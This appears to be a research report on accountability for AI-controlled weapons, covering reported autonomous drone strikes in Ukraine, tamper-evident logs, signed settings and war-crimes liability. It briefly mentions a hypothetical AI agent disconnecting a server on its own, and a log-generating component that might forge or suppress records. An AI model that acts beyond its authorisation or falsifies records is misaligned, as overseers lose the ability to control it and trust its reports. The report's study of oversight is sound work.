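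Outsiders confirmed only part of this. Ukrainian officials showed reporters two drones that had not exploded, and the reporters photographed the module inside each. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) reports that Nvidia identified the hardware from photographs. The company denies selling the modules in Russia but says resellers offer them widely. The identification supports the claim about the hardware but not the one about the decision. The same kind of module has been found in a Russian cruise missile. Meduza notes that the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the newspaper's article.

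The evidence came from Ukraine, which was the side attacked and had both the wreckage and a reason to publicise the case. Ukraine is also testing AI systems that choose their own targets, in Russian-occupied Crimea, so it is not a neutral judge of the technology. Its findings may still be correct. The lack of an antenna is easy to check, and a neutral laboratory could examine the code. But Russia has the orders, the route plan and any earlier test reports, and without them nobody can establish who made which decisions.

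Kateryna Bondar, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, called the strike the first documented case of a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting killing civilians. Ruberry (2026), in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, writes more cautiously of "what experts believe are the first" such deaths. Zaporizhzhia's air defence commander, Colonel Serhiy Minaiev, said "machines are making decisions to strike". That may well be true of these drones in general, but this one didn't reach its target.

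The choice of target may therefore not have caused the deaths. A drone with a fixed aim point could have hit the same wall if its route was too low. But if the drone selected a tank behind the building and turned towards it, the selection did contribute. Investigators could tell which happened if the drone had recorded its flight path and when it chose a target. Either explanation would lead them to the route planner and the engineers who built the navigation, and the second would also lead them to the people who trained the recognition software.

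It is also uncertain whether the drone was autonomous in the sense that states adopted in September. It was if the operator named a category, such as propane tanks, and the drone was to find one. If the operator had already identified the tanks at this station as a specific group, the chair's explanation of the text might exclude the drone. Investigators can't settle this from the wreckage, because the answer depends on what the operator had determined before launch.

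Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously*, asks who intended the deaths and answers that the operators chose "a target category, not a victim". Nobody appears to have picked out these three people, as he says, but if the Ukrainian account is correct, someone chose a petrol station in a city, beside an apartment building. An investigator could ask that person what military advantage they expected and what they did to find out who would be there, without knowing anything about the drone's software.

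Castellanos-Jankiewicz also argues that when drones fly without a link, nobody can verify afterwards what they saw or targeted. That claim is too strong, since the investigators at Zaporizhzhia recovered a good deal from drones that had transmitted nothing. But they were lucky that the modules were unencrypted. An army with better security would have kept the code from them, probably for good military reasons, so in future the attacking state may be the only one able to establish what its drones saw or targeted.

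### The swarm near Bakhmut

A Ukrainian attack around mid-2024 may have been the first in which fully autonomous drones killed people. Almost everything known about it comes from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who heads the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center. At a press event hosted by a Ukrainian embassy in June 2026, he told *New Scientist* that ten quadcopters had flown to the front, switched to an AI-controlled "Terminator mode" and attacked whatever targets they found in a set area. Tom's Hardware quotes him as saying, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead." Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) places the test near Chasiv Yar, a town west of Bakhmut.

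The army carried out at least the first post-engagement step when it flew human-piloted drones over the area and found "a couple of soldiers, one truck". But the pictures alone couldn't show what killed the soldiers, because artillery and ordinary drones also kill people on that front. To show that the swarm did it, investigators would need pictures taken shortly before the attack or recordings from the quadcopters. Small Wars Journal notes that weapons with little or no data link may leave neither operator logs nor video, which makes violations harder to verify and easier to deny.

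Kyiv has not confirmed the test. A Ukrainian commander said his own drone pilots use only semi-autonomous systems, according to InternetUA's *Україна провела випробування, під час якого повністю автономні дрони знищили російських військових* (2026). His statement does not rule out a one-off test by another unit. Kokhanovskyy was well placed to know what happened, but he also makes drones and may benefit from a reputation for effective ones.

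In Zaporizhzhia, investigators have the weapon but not the orders. Near Bakhmut, the maker has described the instruction, but no outside investigator is known to have examined the weapons. His description is still troubling, because if the drones attacked everything they found in the area, a reviewer would have to ask how they could have spared a wounded or surrendering soldier, and how anyone knew that no civilians were there. Those questions apply even if everyone who died was a lawful target.

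### What a report changes for the next mission

After the first wrong strike, the commander of the fuel-truck munition can say that she relied on the test results. Suppose she then learns from an inquiry that version 12 of the software mistakes dusty milk tankers for fuel trucks. If she sends version 12 down the same dusty road the next day, with the same settings, she is knowingly accepting that danger. Whether that could make her guilty of a crime depends on the rules about intent and command responsibility, but in any forum she would have to explain why she launched.

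The finding doesn't always require her to ground the weapon. She could raise the threshold, wait for rain or require an operator to approve each strike. If her only alternative is artillery, which might kill more civilians, she may be right to keep using the munition. But she must compare the two before launching, because an investigator will ask for that comparison.

A report affects only the people it reaches. The Patriot crews, for example, had not heard about the weakness that testers had found. A report on version 12 should therefore go to every commander who uses that version, to its engineers and to the officials who approved it. It should also be specific, because a warning that "the software may misidentify vehicles" would not help a commander plan a mission.

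An army can also learn of a danger from outsiders' allegations. Ukraine says that Russia had been testing autonomous drones in Zaporizhzhia since May. If earlier drones had hit buildings and their crews had reported it, whoever approved the launch on 6 July knew of the danger. No public evidence shows whether this happened. But since August, a Russian officer who has read the coverage and sends the same drones past apartment buildings can't say that nobody had raised the problem. An officer needn't believe everything the enemy publishes, but has good reason to check a specific allegation when the army is able to.

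### The incentive not to report

A commander may prefer not to write a report if it would make the next launch harder to defend. She may also fear a reprimand or the loss of a weapon her unit depends on. The manufacturer could lose its contract. In the example of the 40 strikes, six hit civilian vehicles. If units report only two of those six, the recorded rate matches the expected 5% and the faulty version stays in use.

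The law discourages commanders, to some extent, from staying silent about violations. They have a duty to report them, and under the rules on command responsibility a superior can be liable for what she should have known. But these rules can be enforced only after someone discovers that a commander failed to report.

One remedy is to protect people who report in good faith. In American civil aviation, pilots who promptly report an unintentional mistake to a confidential system run by NASA can often avoid a penalty from the regulator. The protection does not cover crimes or accidents. An army could promise not to discipline a commander for an honest mistake that she reports within a day, and punish concealment more severely than the mistake itself. It could not promise immunity for war crimes, because the Geneva Conventions require states to pursue grave breaches, so protection would be weakest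 in the cases with the most serious consequences.

An office outside the commander's chain of command could receive the munition's data automatically after every mission and open an inquiry itself, which is safer than letting her decide whether to investigate. Civilians and aid organisations should also be able to send the office allegations, since they may know long before the army does that a tanker belonged to a dairy.

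That office could also examine a random sample of strikes, including those that units had recorded as successes. If it checked 8 of the 40 strikes, it would have about a 60% chance of picking at least one of the four unreported mistakes. Finding one would be a reason to check the rest. A unit could still avoid this check by losing the data, so the office should treat missing data as an incident that needs its own explanation.

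## Which records must pass between the phases?

An oversight office can notice that data is missing only if someone has decided beforehand which records should exist. A hand-over record is a document or data file that one phase must give the next, so that people can make decisions and investigators can later trace them. These are the main ones for the fuel-truck munition:

| Sender | Receiver | Content | Question it lets someone answer |
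|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | Mission planning | Software version, tested conditions, error rates | Do the tests cover this road in this weather? |
| Engineering | Mission planning | Known failures, conditions from the legal review | What must the commander avoid? |
| Mission planning | Runtime | Signed settings, name of the authorising person | Who set this boundary, and may anyone change it? |
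| Mission planning | Runtime | Intelligence relied on, and its age | Is the estimate of the traffic still good enough? |
| Runtime | Review | Sensor data behind each selection, version running | What did the munition detect, and did it stay within its settings? |
| Runtime | Review | Operator's actions, state of the radio link | Could anyone have stopped the strike? |
| Review | Engineering | Findings, withdrawn versions | What needs fixing before the next approval? |
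| Review | Mission planning | Findings, changed limits, withdrawn versions | May the commander launch the same munition tomorrow? |

### What the records need to contain

A commander can make little use of an error rate unless she knows how many trials it rests on and whether engineers measured it on real trucks or in a simulation. Horvitz, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Key Considerations for the Responsible Development and Fielding of Artificial Intelligence*, asked American national security agencies to document such details, along with the assumptions behind the tests and the changes of setting that require new tests. A crew with an hour to prepare won't read a 300-page test report, so the known failures should be on the first page. Staff should copy the legal reviewer's conditions word for word, because a paraphrase can easily turn "only outside towns" into "avoid towns where possible".

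The signed settings should apply to one munition and one mission. *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing robots, describes a similar record, which authorises one robot to do one class of task at one site and names a responsible person. If the crew loads the same settings onto a second munition, or launches the next day, someone should have to sign again. The age of the intelligence should be measured from when someone observed the road, not from when an analyst finished the report, because a report written ten minutes ago may describe traffic from that morning.

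A missing hand-over can cause harm even if the log is perfect. *SecODD* (Kang, Yun and Choi, 2026) describes a hypothetical case from cyber defence. An AI agent sees files being renamed in bulk on an important server, takes this for an attack and disconnects the server. The organisation had approved a large file transfer, but nobody had told the agent. Investigators could reconstruct everything the agent did, but the fault would lie in the information it never received. In the munition's case, the planning staff might learn of an evacuation along the road and fail to tell the operator.

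During the mission, the munition should also record the vehicles it rejected. Khachatryan argues in *Military AI Challenges Human Accountability* that a record for judging proportionality should include the options that the system or its users considered and rejected. The rejected vehicles' scores would show whether the milk tanker's 0.83 was an outlier or half the civilian trucks on that road came close to the threshold of 0.80.

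Before launch, the crew can compare the console's clock with the munition's and record the difference, so that investigators can tell whether an abort command came before the impact. Suppose the console records an abort command at 14:31:10 and the munition records the impact at 14:31:06. The command seems to have come four seconds after the impact. But if the console's clock was six seconds ahead of the munition's, the operator sent the command two seconds before the impact. If an abort takes one second to work, the command should have prevented the strike, and investigators should look for a fault in the link or the munition.

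A review's findings must also reach the equipment. If investigators withdraw version 12, commanders may not read an email about it, but a launch console with an up-to-date list of withdrawn versions can block its launch.

### Proving which version flew

The console has to identify version 12 reliably. Engineers use a hash for this because anyone can change a file name. A hash is a short number computed from a file's contents, and it serves as the file's fingerprint. The common standard SHA-256 produces a 32-byte hash for a file of any size. Changing one character in the file gives a completely different hash, and there is no known practical way to make a second file with the same one.

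When test staff finish testing version 11, they compute its fingerprint and the approving official signs it. Before launch, the crew's equipment computes the fingerprint of the software on the munition and compares it with the signed one. The fingerprint must cover everything that affects recognition, including the neural network's learned values and the target library, because the same program with a different library is in effect a different weapon. The mission settings need their own fingerprint because they change with every launch.

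A matching fingerprint proves that the munition carries the approved software version, but not that approving it was wise. The match is weak evidence if the munition computes its own fingerprint, because tampered software could return the approved number. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) proposes a remedy for AI agents that would also suit weapons. A separate secure chip computes the fingerprint, the chip's maker vouches for the chip, and an independent party reads the result.

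A digital signature connects a file to a person. The signer uses a secret key to sign the file, and anyone with the matching public key can check that this key was used on exactly this file. If someone moves the boundary of the search area by 300 metres after the commander has signed, the check fails. The signature can still be checked after she changes post, which helps an investigator who arrives four years later. However, it proves only that someone used the commander's key, so if her staff share the key, the signature is weak evidence that she approved the settings herself.

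### Protecting the log from later changes

The event log is the time-stamped record of what the munition sensed and did and what its operators did. It is most at risk after a bad strike, when several people may wish it were different. Engineers can chain its entries together so that changes show:

fingerprint of entry *n* = hash(entry *n* + fingerprint of entry *n* − 1)

If someone changes the milk tanker's score in entry 50 from 0.83 to 0.97 to make the strike look more reasonable, the fingerprints of that entry and every later entry will no longer match. The idea is decades old, and *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a design for logging what AI agents do, cites a 1997 report on secure audit logs.

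A chain alone doesn't stop someone who controls the whole log. They can change entry 50 and recompute every fingerprint after it, or delete the last ten entries and leave a shorter chain that looks intact. The army can guard against both by regularly sending the latest fingerprint to someone else, because anyone who rewrites the log later would have to change that person's copy too.

Who controls the records matters as much as the mathematics that protects them. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* compares an ordinary software log to a logbook that an aircraft's crew writes itself. A flight recorder is more trustworthy because its manufacturer seals it and an independent investigator opens it. With weapons, the company that makes the munition may be to blame for the strike, so it should not be the only party able to open the recorder, and neither should the unit that launched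 the munition. Kang and colleagues recommend a one-way channel for high-impact systems, so that data can flow into the record store but the agent can't rewrite it.

In *Audita*, Du and Chen (2026) tested such protection in simulated incidents by forging entries in two versions of the same record. Without signatures and seals, the forgeries led their analysis to blame an innocent participant in all 450 trials. In the protected version, every forgery failed the check and the result did not change. This is expected from a design that discards anything without a valid signature, so the unprotected result is more informative. Deletions are harder to handle because no signature can restore a lost entry. The system could still detect each deletion and identify who had written the missing entry, and it gave a wider range for each participant's responsibility instead of clearing anyone.

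### What a log cannot prove

A perfect log would show that the munition scored the tanker at 0.83, but not why. The score comes from a calculation with millions of learned values, none of which stands for "tanker" or "dust", so even a record of every step would not give an investigator an explanation that a person could follow. Rerunning the calculation on altered pictures might reveal one, but that requires the engineering records as well as the log.

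Even an exact rerun requires care. Du and Chen found that running several jobs at once on one computer can change how the results are rounded. If the threshold is 0.80, this hardly matters for a score of 0.83, but a score of 0.8001 might fall below the threshold. Investigators should therefore know which hardware the munition used and how it ran the software.

A log also leaves out whatever the system did not record. It can show that an alert appeared on the operator's screen, but not that she read it. If the commander telephoned her to say "let it run", the log shows only that she did not intervene. Du and Chen measured this kind of loss by moving 31% of the coordination between simulated participants off the recorded channel. Their system then failed to attribute part of the responsibility, but in 1,200 trials it never attributed that part to anyone else.

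People can also sign false statements. An intelligence officer's signature on a report of ten fuel trucks on the road proves that the officer reported ten, but the count could still be wrong.

Du and Chen prove more generally that an auditor who sees only the record cannot both clear everyone who followed their duties and catch every wrong output that caused harm, because people and machines sometimes follow all the rules and still get it wrong. If the munition stayed inside its area, ran the approved version and correctly applied its threshold, its log will look the same whether it hit a fuel truck or a milk tanker that resembles one. To find out which it hit, someone still has to examine the wreck or ask the dairy.

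### The last seconds of a one-way weapon

The fuel-truck munition can return with its log if nobody shoots it down. A munition that destroys itself when it strikes has to send its log by radio before impact, or the log may be lost.

In a hypothetical example, a one-way munition has a 10 kbit/s link. Its event data for one selection (time, position, score, version and link state) is 2 kB, or 16 kbit, and takes 1.6 seconds to send. The picture on which the selection was based is 200 kB, or 1,600 kbit, and takes another 160 seconds.

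| What the munition sends | Size | Time at 10 kbit/s |
|---|---|---|
| Fingerprint of the picture | 32 bytes | 0.03 seconds |
| Event data | 2 kB | 1.6 seconds |
| Small picture of the truck only | 20 kB | 16 seconds |
| Full picture | 200 kB | 160 seconds |

If the munition hits its target 20 seconds after selecting it, it can send the first three items in that order, with about two seconds to spare, but the full picture won't arrive. The calculation leaves out lost data and the time the radio takes to connect, so in practice even the small picture may arrive incomplete. An operator who is to veto a strike needs a much faster link, with more than 500 kbit/s to receive the full picture in three seconds.

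The munition could circle for 160 seconds while it sends the full picture. In that time, a truck at 60 km/h would travel about 2.7 km and might leave the search area or reach a village. The commander might accept that on a quiet road, but probably not against a target that shoots back. Engineers can instead have the munition send the small picture and keep the full one in memory. If someone recovers the memory, the fingerprint that arrived by radio proves that nobody has altered the full picture since, but the fingerprint can't be used to reconstruct the picture if the memory burned.

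Jamming can block even the 32 bytes. A munition that returns can store its log and send it later, but a one-way munition that strikes while the enemy is jamming it cannot. Engineers could have it transmit to a nearby drone over a short-range link, which is harder to jam, and the drone would bring the data back. This requires a second aircraft, and transmitting may reveal where both are. Engineers could also put the memory in a capsule that survives the explosion, as a flight recorder survives a crash. But the capsule adds weight to a cheap weapon and lands on the enemy's side of the front, where the enemy may be the first to read it, as happened with the unencrypted modules in Zaporizhzhia.

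If none of this works, investigators still have everything the army stored before launch: the version's fingerprint, the signed settings and the intelligence. The ground station can also record when it lost contact, so investigators can tell whether an operator ignored an alert or never received it. These records are enough to question the commander, but they don't show what the munition's sensor detected. A commander who launches a one-way munition into heavy jamming knows in advance that the sensor evidence will probably be lost. She should have to record why she accepted that, and send a drone to photograph the wreck.

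### Secrecy and trade secrets

Armed forces have good reasons not to show their logs to outsiders. An enemy who learned the match threshold and saw a few hundred scored pictures could build better decoys, or paint its fuel trucks to score just below that threshold. Horvitz and colleagues warned in 2021 that the interfaces built for auditing an AI system can help an adversary work out how its algorithm behaves.

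The army could prove that a record exists without revealing it. After each strike, it could give an outside body a cryptographic hash of the log and keep the log itself. If a court or commission later gets access to the log, it can use the hash to check that the log is the original. The army should add a long random number to each record before hashing it. Otherwise an enemy could guess short entries, for instance by hashing every plausible search area until one matched. This scheme may also help a state that wants to show restraint. *Verification Is Possible* (Altmann 2024) argues that secure records can help prove that people controlled the attacks of armed uncrewed vehicles.

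A fingerprint keeps an army from replacing the log with a more favorable one, but the army can still withhold the original. Forcing it to disclose the log requires a court, a parliament or whatever traceability duties states eventually accept.

Khachatryan notes that suppliers' proprietary protections can prevent independent scrutiny, which limits what lawyers and commanders can test. A company may fear that competitors will obtain its training images or the values its network has learned. That justifies restricting who sees them, but not withholding them from investigators. The purchase contract can require the company to deposit each approved version of the software with an independent custodian, together with the training data and the equipment needed to run it. Investigators could then test the software with altered images in a secure laboratory without taking a copy away. The deposit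 would also remain available if the company went bankrupt. The ministry has to ask for the deposit before it signs the contract, because a supplier has little reason to agree once the army depends on the weapon.

### Arkin's responsibility advisor

Proposals to build such records into weapons go back at least to 2009. The philosopher Robert Sparrow had argued that using fully autonomous robots in war was unethical because nobody could fairly be held responsible for the robots' crimes. Arkin, Wagner and Duncan (2009), in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, replied that the problem is solvable if people accept responsibility explicitly at every step. They designed a program, the "responsibility advisor", to make people do so.

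An operator first enters her name, military number and date of last training, which the program checks against a central database. She chooses a mission that her commander has already approved. The program then shows her, one at a time, the mission's obligations to use force, with cases from the news that illustrate each. It also shows any prohibitions that have changed since her training. She must accept each one before continuing, and finally types her name to take responsibility for the mission. The people who write the rules, and those who translate them into code, must also accept responsibility for their part. A companion report, *An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System* (Arkin, Ulam and Duncan, 2009), required every rule in the robot's software to carry both a short and a detailed description in words, so that the advisory program could display it.

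In this design, the operator can immediately stop the robot from firing without anyone else's approval. Two people must separately authorise the robot to fire against its rules, and the program immediately notifies military lawyers and international authorities. Arkin and colleagues added that it might be wiser not to let anyone authorise forbidden attacks at all.

An experimenter tested the part of the program that had been built by posing as a new user in two scenarios. In one, based on a 2006 news report, Taliban fighters had gathered in a cemetery. The program correctly displayed the obligation to fire on such fighters and the prohibition on doing so near cultural property. The test showed that the program found the right rules, but not that people who read them make better decisions. After dozens of missions, an operator may click through the screens without reading them.

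The approach also assumed that a robot's rules are readable statements, and Arkin and colleagues advised against using neural networks in the parts that applied them. The fuel-truck munition can have a readable rule such as "attack only military fuel trucks", but whether it complies depends on which vehicles a neural network classifies as military fuel trucks.

### From a call for audit trails to the designs of 2026

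By 2021, the concern extended beyond armed robots to AI throughout national security. Horvitz and colleagues wrote their guidance for the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised Congress and included the guidance in its final report. They asked agencies to log how developers build and test a system, what it does in operation and how people use it. They also asked agencies to support forensic analysis when a criminal investigation requires it. They acknowledged that standards for such audit trails did not yet exist.

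*Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026) points out that rules for vehicle software already require this kind of traceability, but no equivalent rule covers AI agents in drones and robots. According to the paper, the first requirement covering several fields will probably come only after an accident.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) sets out the most detailed proposal for defence, the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA). Its register would list every autonomous system with the legal person behind it and the officer accountable for it. Australian defence policy already requires such an officer, and the armed forces must document each transfer of accountability to a successor. Under AULA, a planner would write the mission plan as an ordinary military order and pair its paragraphs with rules that a computer can check. The approving officer's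 signature would put the plan into effect and be recorded.

Blycha and colleagues describe a fictional exercise in which an unarmed rescue drone flies through mountains and loses its communications link. A separate chip on board checks each manoeuvre against the plan and blocks any that break it. The drone has no authority beyond the limits in the plan, even when nobody can reach it. When the link returns, the drone sends back a record of every check.

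This would work well for the munition's area and time limit, because a chip can compare a position with a boundary. It would help less with the choice of truck, since the chip would have to rely on the recognition software to identify the object. Blycha and colleagues leave judgements of distinction and proportionality to the commander and the legal officer. They also list as an open problem the risk that the component generating the records might forge or suppress them. Their system records an officer's approval of a plan but can't prevent the officer from approving it without thinking.

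SecODD covers AI agents that defend computer networks. It would tie every command to the exact versions of the model, instructions and other software that produced it. It also lists each party's role, authority and duties, and the evidence that party should be able to produce. A supplier, for example, must disclose known limits and should be able to show its test reports. An army could use such a list before an incident to check which parties would be unable to account for their actions.

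Kang and colleagues also measure how much of the required evidence is available after an incident, and in their examples 95% is enough. For a weapon, a percentage alone could be misleading. The munition's log would pass with 19 of its 20 required items, even if the missing one were the picture of the truck.

Audita makes the most use of the records. Each participant signs its messages and cites the earlier messages it acted on. A launch order would cite the traffic estimate, so an investigator could follow the citations back from the strike. The system then reruns the incident without a particular command to see whether the harm would still have happened. It assigned no blame in 300 simulated accidents that were nobody's fault. Language models that only read the logs assigned blame every time, even though their instructions allowed the answer "none". This is a risk for any army that plans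 to have a chatbot summarise its strike logs.

| Design | Field | What its developers have tested |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility advisor | Armed robots | Partial prototype, with an experimenter as the user in two scenarios |
| AULA | AI agents in general, including defence | No results yet from simulations under way; lethal weapons left for a later paper |
| SecODD | Cyber defence | Two hypothetical incidents, worked through on paper |
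| Audita | Groups of AI agents and robots | Language models solving school mathematics problems, and simulated robot incidents based on 42 real accident records |

None of these tests involved a physical weapon, a jammed link or a log destroyed by fire. The fingerprints and signatures are long-established techniques, and an army could start using them before its next launch. But the records might not be enough for an investigator. An army could test this cheaply by planting a fault in a training munition, flying it against a dummy truck, and giving the records to investigators who haven't been told what the fault is.

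## Can criminal law reach a decision made long before the attack?

Suppose the fuel-truck munition burns a milk tanker and kills its driver. Investigators can show from the records who wrote the recognition software, who chose the match threshold and who ordered the launch. A prosecutor would still have to prove that one of these people committed a crime, and many fatal mistakes in war are not crimes.

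### What a conviction needs

A war-crimes conviction requires a prohibited act, conduct by the accused that contributed to it, and a guilty state of mind. None of these requirements limits how long before the attack the accused may have acted. Someone who sets a time bomb is just as guilty if it explodes a week later.

The most likely charge would be attacking civilians. The Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC), makes it a crime to direct such an attack intentionally, even if nobody is hurt. Under Additional Protocol I, the attack must also cause death or injury. *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (SIPRI, 2022) expects this difference to matter, because it may be hard to prove that an attack caused a death if nobody can explain how the weapon reached its decision. SIPRI also notes that failing to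 take precautions is not a war crime in itself, although a court may treat it as evidence that a commander meant to hit civilians.

The accused's state of mind is usually the hardest part to prove. Article 30 of the Rome Statute requires "intent and knowledge" unless another rule applies. A person intends a result if she means to cause it or knows that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Accountability* (McDougall, 2019) explains that ICC judges interpreted this knowledge as "virtual certainty" in the case of Germain Katanga, a Congolese militia leader. To be guilty of attacking civilians, the accused must have intended civilians to be the object of the attack. Murder is somewhat easier to prove, since it is enough that she knew a death would follow and knew the facts that made the victim a civilian. If she honestly mistook a civilian tanker for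 a military truck, she has a defence.

When a soldier shoots a civilian, one person usually supplies all the elements of the crime within seconds. With the munition, they are spread over different people. The engineer may know that the software confuses dusty milk tankers with fuel trucks, but not that anyone will send the munition down a road used by a dairy. The commander knows the road but may not know that dust causes this error. The officer reviewing the strike learns both facts only after the driver is dead. A prosecutor can't add the engineer's knowledge to the commander's, because the guilty state of mind has to belong to one person.

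A hand-over record can bring that knowledge together before the launch. If the commander has signed for a warning about dusty tankers, she knows about both the fault and the road, and can no longer say she was mistaken about what the munition might hit.

### Can a court convict the engineer?

It can if the programmer meant to cause the harm. According to McDougall, a programmer who secretly programs a weapon to attack civilians could be guilty as an indirect perpetrator. This is someone who commits a crime through an innocent person, in this case the commander who launches the weapon. If the programmer and commander planned the attack together, both are perpetrators.

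Most engineers have no such plan, so lawyers have looked at aiding and abetting. The legal scholars Tim McFarland and Tim McCormack concluded that a prosecution on this basis would probably fail under current law. As McDougall reports, they found three obstacles:

- A war crime has to be connected to an armed conflict, and engineers usually finish their work before the conflict begins.
- Courts have not clearly accepted that a person can aid a crime before anyone commits it.
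- Under the Rome Statute, the helper must act "for the purpose of facilitating" the crime. An engineer who only wants to meet a deadline doesn't have that purpose, even if she suspects that the army will misuse the weapon.

McDougall adds a fourth obstacle, which is that a person can only aid a crime that someone else commits. If the commander launched the munition in good faith, there may be no crime for the engineer to have aided.

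The first obstacle matters less when engineers update software every week, because their work then continues during the conflict. They may also know a great deal about how the army is using the weapon. But weekly updates don't make it easier to show that an engineer wanted to help someone kill civilians.

Bo (2024), in *Are Programmers in or out of Control?*, sets aside aiding and abetting and asks whether programmers could be perpetrators. The first difficulty is causation. Lawyers often ask whether a death would have happened "but for" the accused's conduct, but almost everyone who worked on the munition would meet that test. Bo would limit responsibility to risks that a programmer could understand and foresee, and that it was her job to prevent. An engineer who designed the recognition software badly might then have legally caused the strike, but not if the strike happened because another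 company had mislabelled the training images and she had no way of knowing.

Bo also argues that programmers' control continues after they finish writing the code, because their choices take effect when the weapon acts. This argument would help connect peacetime work with a later war.

It is a sensible way to decide whose work caused a strike, but it doesn't establish a guilty state of mind. Bo accepts that negligence isn't enough for a war crime. Recklessness might be. If it isn't, most foreseeable cases against programmers would fail, because few programmers want a weapon to kill civilians, though many might knowingly take the risk that it will.

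A civilian case suggests that prosecutors may prefer to charge the user even when the law allows charges for negligence. In 2018 an Uber test car in autonomous mode killed a pedestrian in Arizona. As Bo recounts, American safety investigators found failings by both the safety driver and Uber. Prosecutors charged the driver, but the criminal investigation of Uber ended in 2019. One road accident is weak evidence of how a military court would act, although the driver's position was much like that of an operator supervising a munition.

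Boutin argues that prosecuting developers for anything other than intentional wrongdoing would probably make them scapegoats, since harm usually results from a combination of design choices, human errors and circumstances. That concern is fair for an engineer whose tests missed the problem with dust, but much less persuasive for one who found the problem and deleted it from her report. Under Article 30, even she might escape conviction unless she was virtually certain that people would die.

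### The commander who launches

The commander is easier to prosecute than the engineer because she chose the road and the day. If she sets the munition to attack civilian tankers, she has direct intent. If she does not want to kill civilians but is virtually certain that the munition will kill some by mistake, she may have the intent required for murder. The case is difficult if she knows only that there is a serious risk of such deaths.

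Recklessness means knowingly taking an unjustifiable risk of causing harm. Many European legal systems use a related idea, *dolus eventualis*, for someone who foresees a harmful result and accepts that it may happen. Negligence means failing to notice a risk that a person should have noticed.

Under Additional Protocol I, attacking civilians is a crime only if a person does it "wilfully". In cases such as those of the Bosnian Serb leader Radovan Karadžić and the Yugoslav general Pavle Strugar, the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that "wilfully" includes recklessness but not negligence. The Red Cross commentary on the protocol gives the word the same meaning.

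The Rome Statute appears stricter. Many scholars think Article 30 excludes recklessness, and Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) describes the Katanga case as confirming this reading. Others argue that the word "intentionally" in the statute's list of war crimes sets a separate standard, which might include *dolus eventualis*. SIPRI treats the question as unsettled.

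The Yugoslavia tribunal closed in 2017, but national courts can still apply the lower standard if their law allows it. A national court might therefore convict a commander whom the ICC would acquit.

In the earlier traffic example, a commander's criminal liability could depend on whether the standard is "virtual certainty" or recklessness. With 10 military fuel trucks among 200 vehicles, the looser match threshold gave a roughly even chance that at least one of the munition's two strikes would hit a civilian vehicle. If only 2 of the 200 vehicles are military, that chance rises to about nine in ten. Even that is probably not "virtual certainty", but a commander who knew the figure and could have chosen the stricter threshold with little downside would have a weak defence against a charge of recklessness.

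Now suppose she launches ten missions, each with an even chance of hitting a civilian vehicle. The chance that at least one will is about 99.9%, so she can be virtually certain that the munition will hit civilians at some point, but not on any particular mission. A prosecutor might argue that the ten missions were one operation. A court would have reason to hesitate, because any army that fights a long war knows that some of its attacks will hit civilians by mistake, and the law does not treat all of those deaths as murder.

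Records from before the attack can help prove what a commander knew. SIPRI suggests that a court could infer intent or knowledge if someone used a weapon outside the circumstances authorised by its legal review. If the review ruled out use over towns and the commander sent the weapon over one, she would have to explain why she ignored the condition.

The law is less clear when someone fails to stop an attack. An operator may recognise a milk tanker on her screen, have time to abort and do nothing. States could not agree on a general rule about omissions when they negotiated the Rome Statute. Boulanin and Bo (2023), in *Three lessons on the regulation of autonomous weapons systems*, ask whether failing to suspend such an attack would count as deliberately attacking civilians, and want states to settle what users must know and do. The case would be stronger against a commander who launched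 the munition and then refused to recall it, because she also started the attack.

### Can a machine be a subordinate?

Command responsibility makes a superior liable if she knew, or should have known, of crimes by her subordinates and failed to prevent or punish them. Prosecutors would like to use this rule because it is much easier to show that a commander should have known something than that she was virtually certain of it.

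Some lawyers would apply command responsibility to the weapon itself. Buchan and Tsagourias (2020) argue that a commander's control over an autonomous cyber weapon resembles her control over soldiers, because she can direct it, restrict it to an area and withdraw it. They would also expect her to keep up with the technology, so she could be negligent if she knew that an available update would make the weapon more accurate and didn't install it. The Lieber Institute's post suggests that a commander could be liable for deploying a weapon with serious, foreseeable defects, but also says that a rule designed for human hierarchies fails when lawyers apply it to machines.

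In *A Weapon is No Subordinate*, Spadaro (2023) rejects the comparison between autonomous weapons and subordinates. The ICC's signs of effective control over subordinates include the power to promote and discipline them, which makes no sense for a munition. A commander can restrict or withdraw an autonomous weapon, but she can do the same with any other weapon, and that doesn't make it a subordinate. Command responsibility also requires a complete crime by someone a court can punish, and a machine can't have the guilty state of mind needed for a crime.

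Spadaro has the better argument. States agree that nobody can transfer accountability to a machine, and treating the munition as a criminal would also conflict with that principle. McDougall points out that if a commander did something seriously wrong, a prosecutor can probably charge her as a perpetrator anyway, but would have to prove more because the "should have known" standard would no longer apply.

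Command responsibility still covers the people involved. Suppose a colonel supervises the commander. If the commander deliberately attacks civilian tankers, and the colonel should have known and did nothing, the colonel can be liable. If the commander makes an honest mistake, she commits no crime, so the colonel has none to prevent or punish.

The duty to punish also covers decisions made after the attack. A colonel who learns from an inquiry that the commander meant to burn civilian tankers, and then hides the file, can be liable even though she could not have saved the driver. She has to take the necessary steps within her power, such as sending the case to authorities who can prosecute it, but she doesn't have to hold a trial herself. The duty doesn't apply to a damage assessor who keeps quiet, because he has no subordinates, but he may face discipline.

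Commanders are difficult to convict even when all their subordinates are human. The ICC's appeals judges acquitted the Congolese politician Jean-Pierre Bemba of crimes committed by his troops. McDougall writes that this was partly because he was a remote commander.

### What Schmitt and Castellanos-Jankiewicz disagree about

The American legal scholar Michael Schmitt defended autonomous weapons against calls for a ban. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and IHL* (2013), he stressed that a legal review examines the weapon itself, not its use in a particular attack, so someone must still judge each use. As Castellanos-Jankiewicz summarises his view, the people who deploy a weapon remain responsible for what follows, including for their assessment of precautions.

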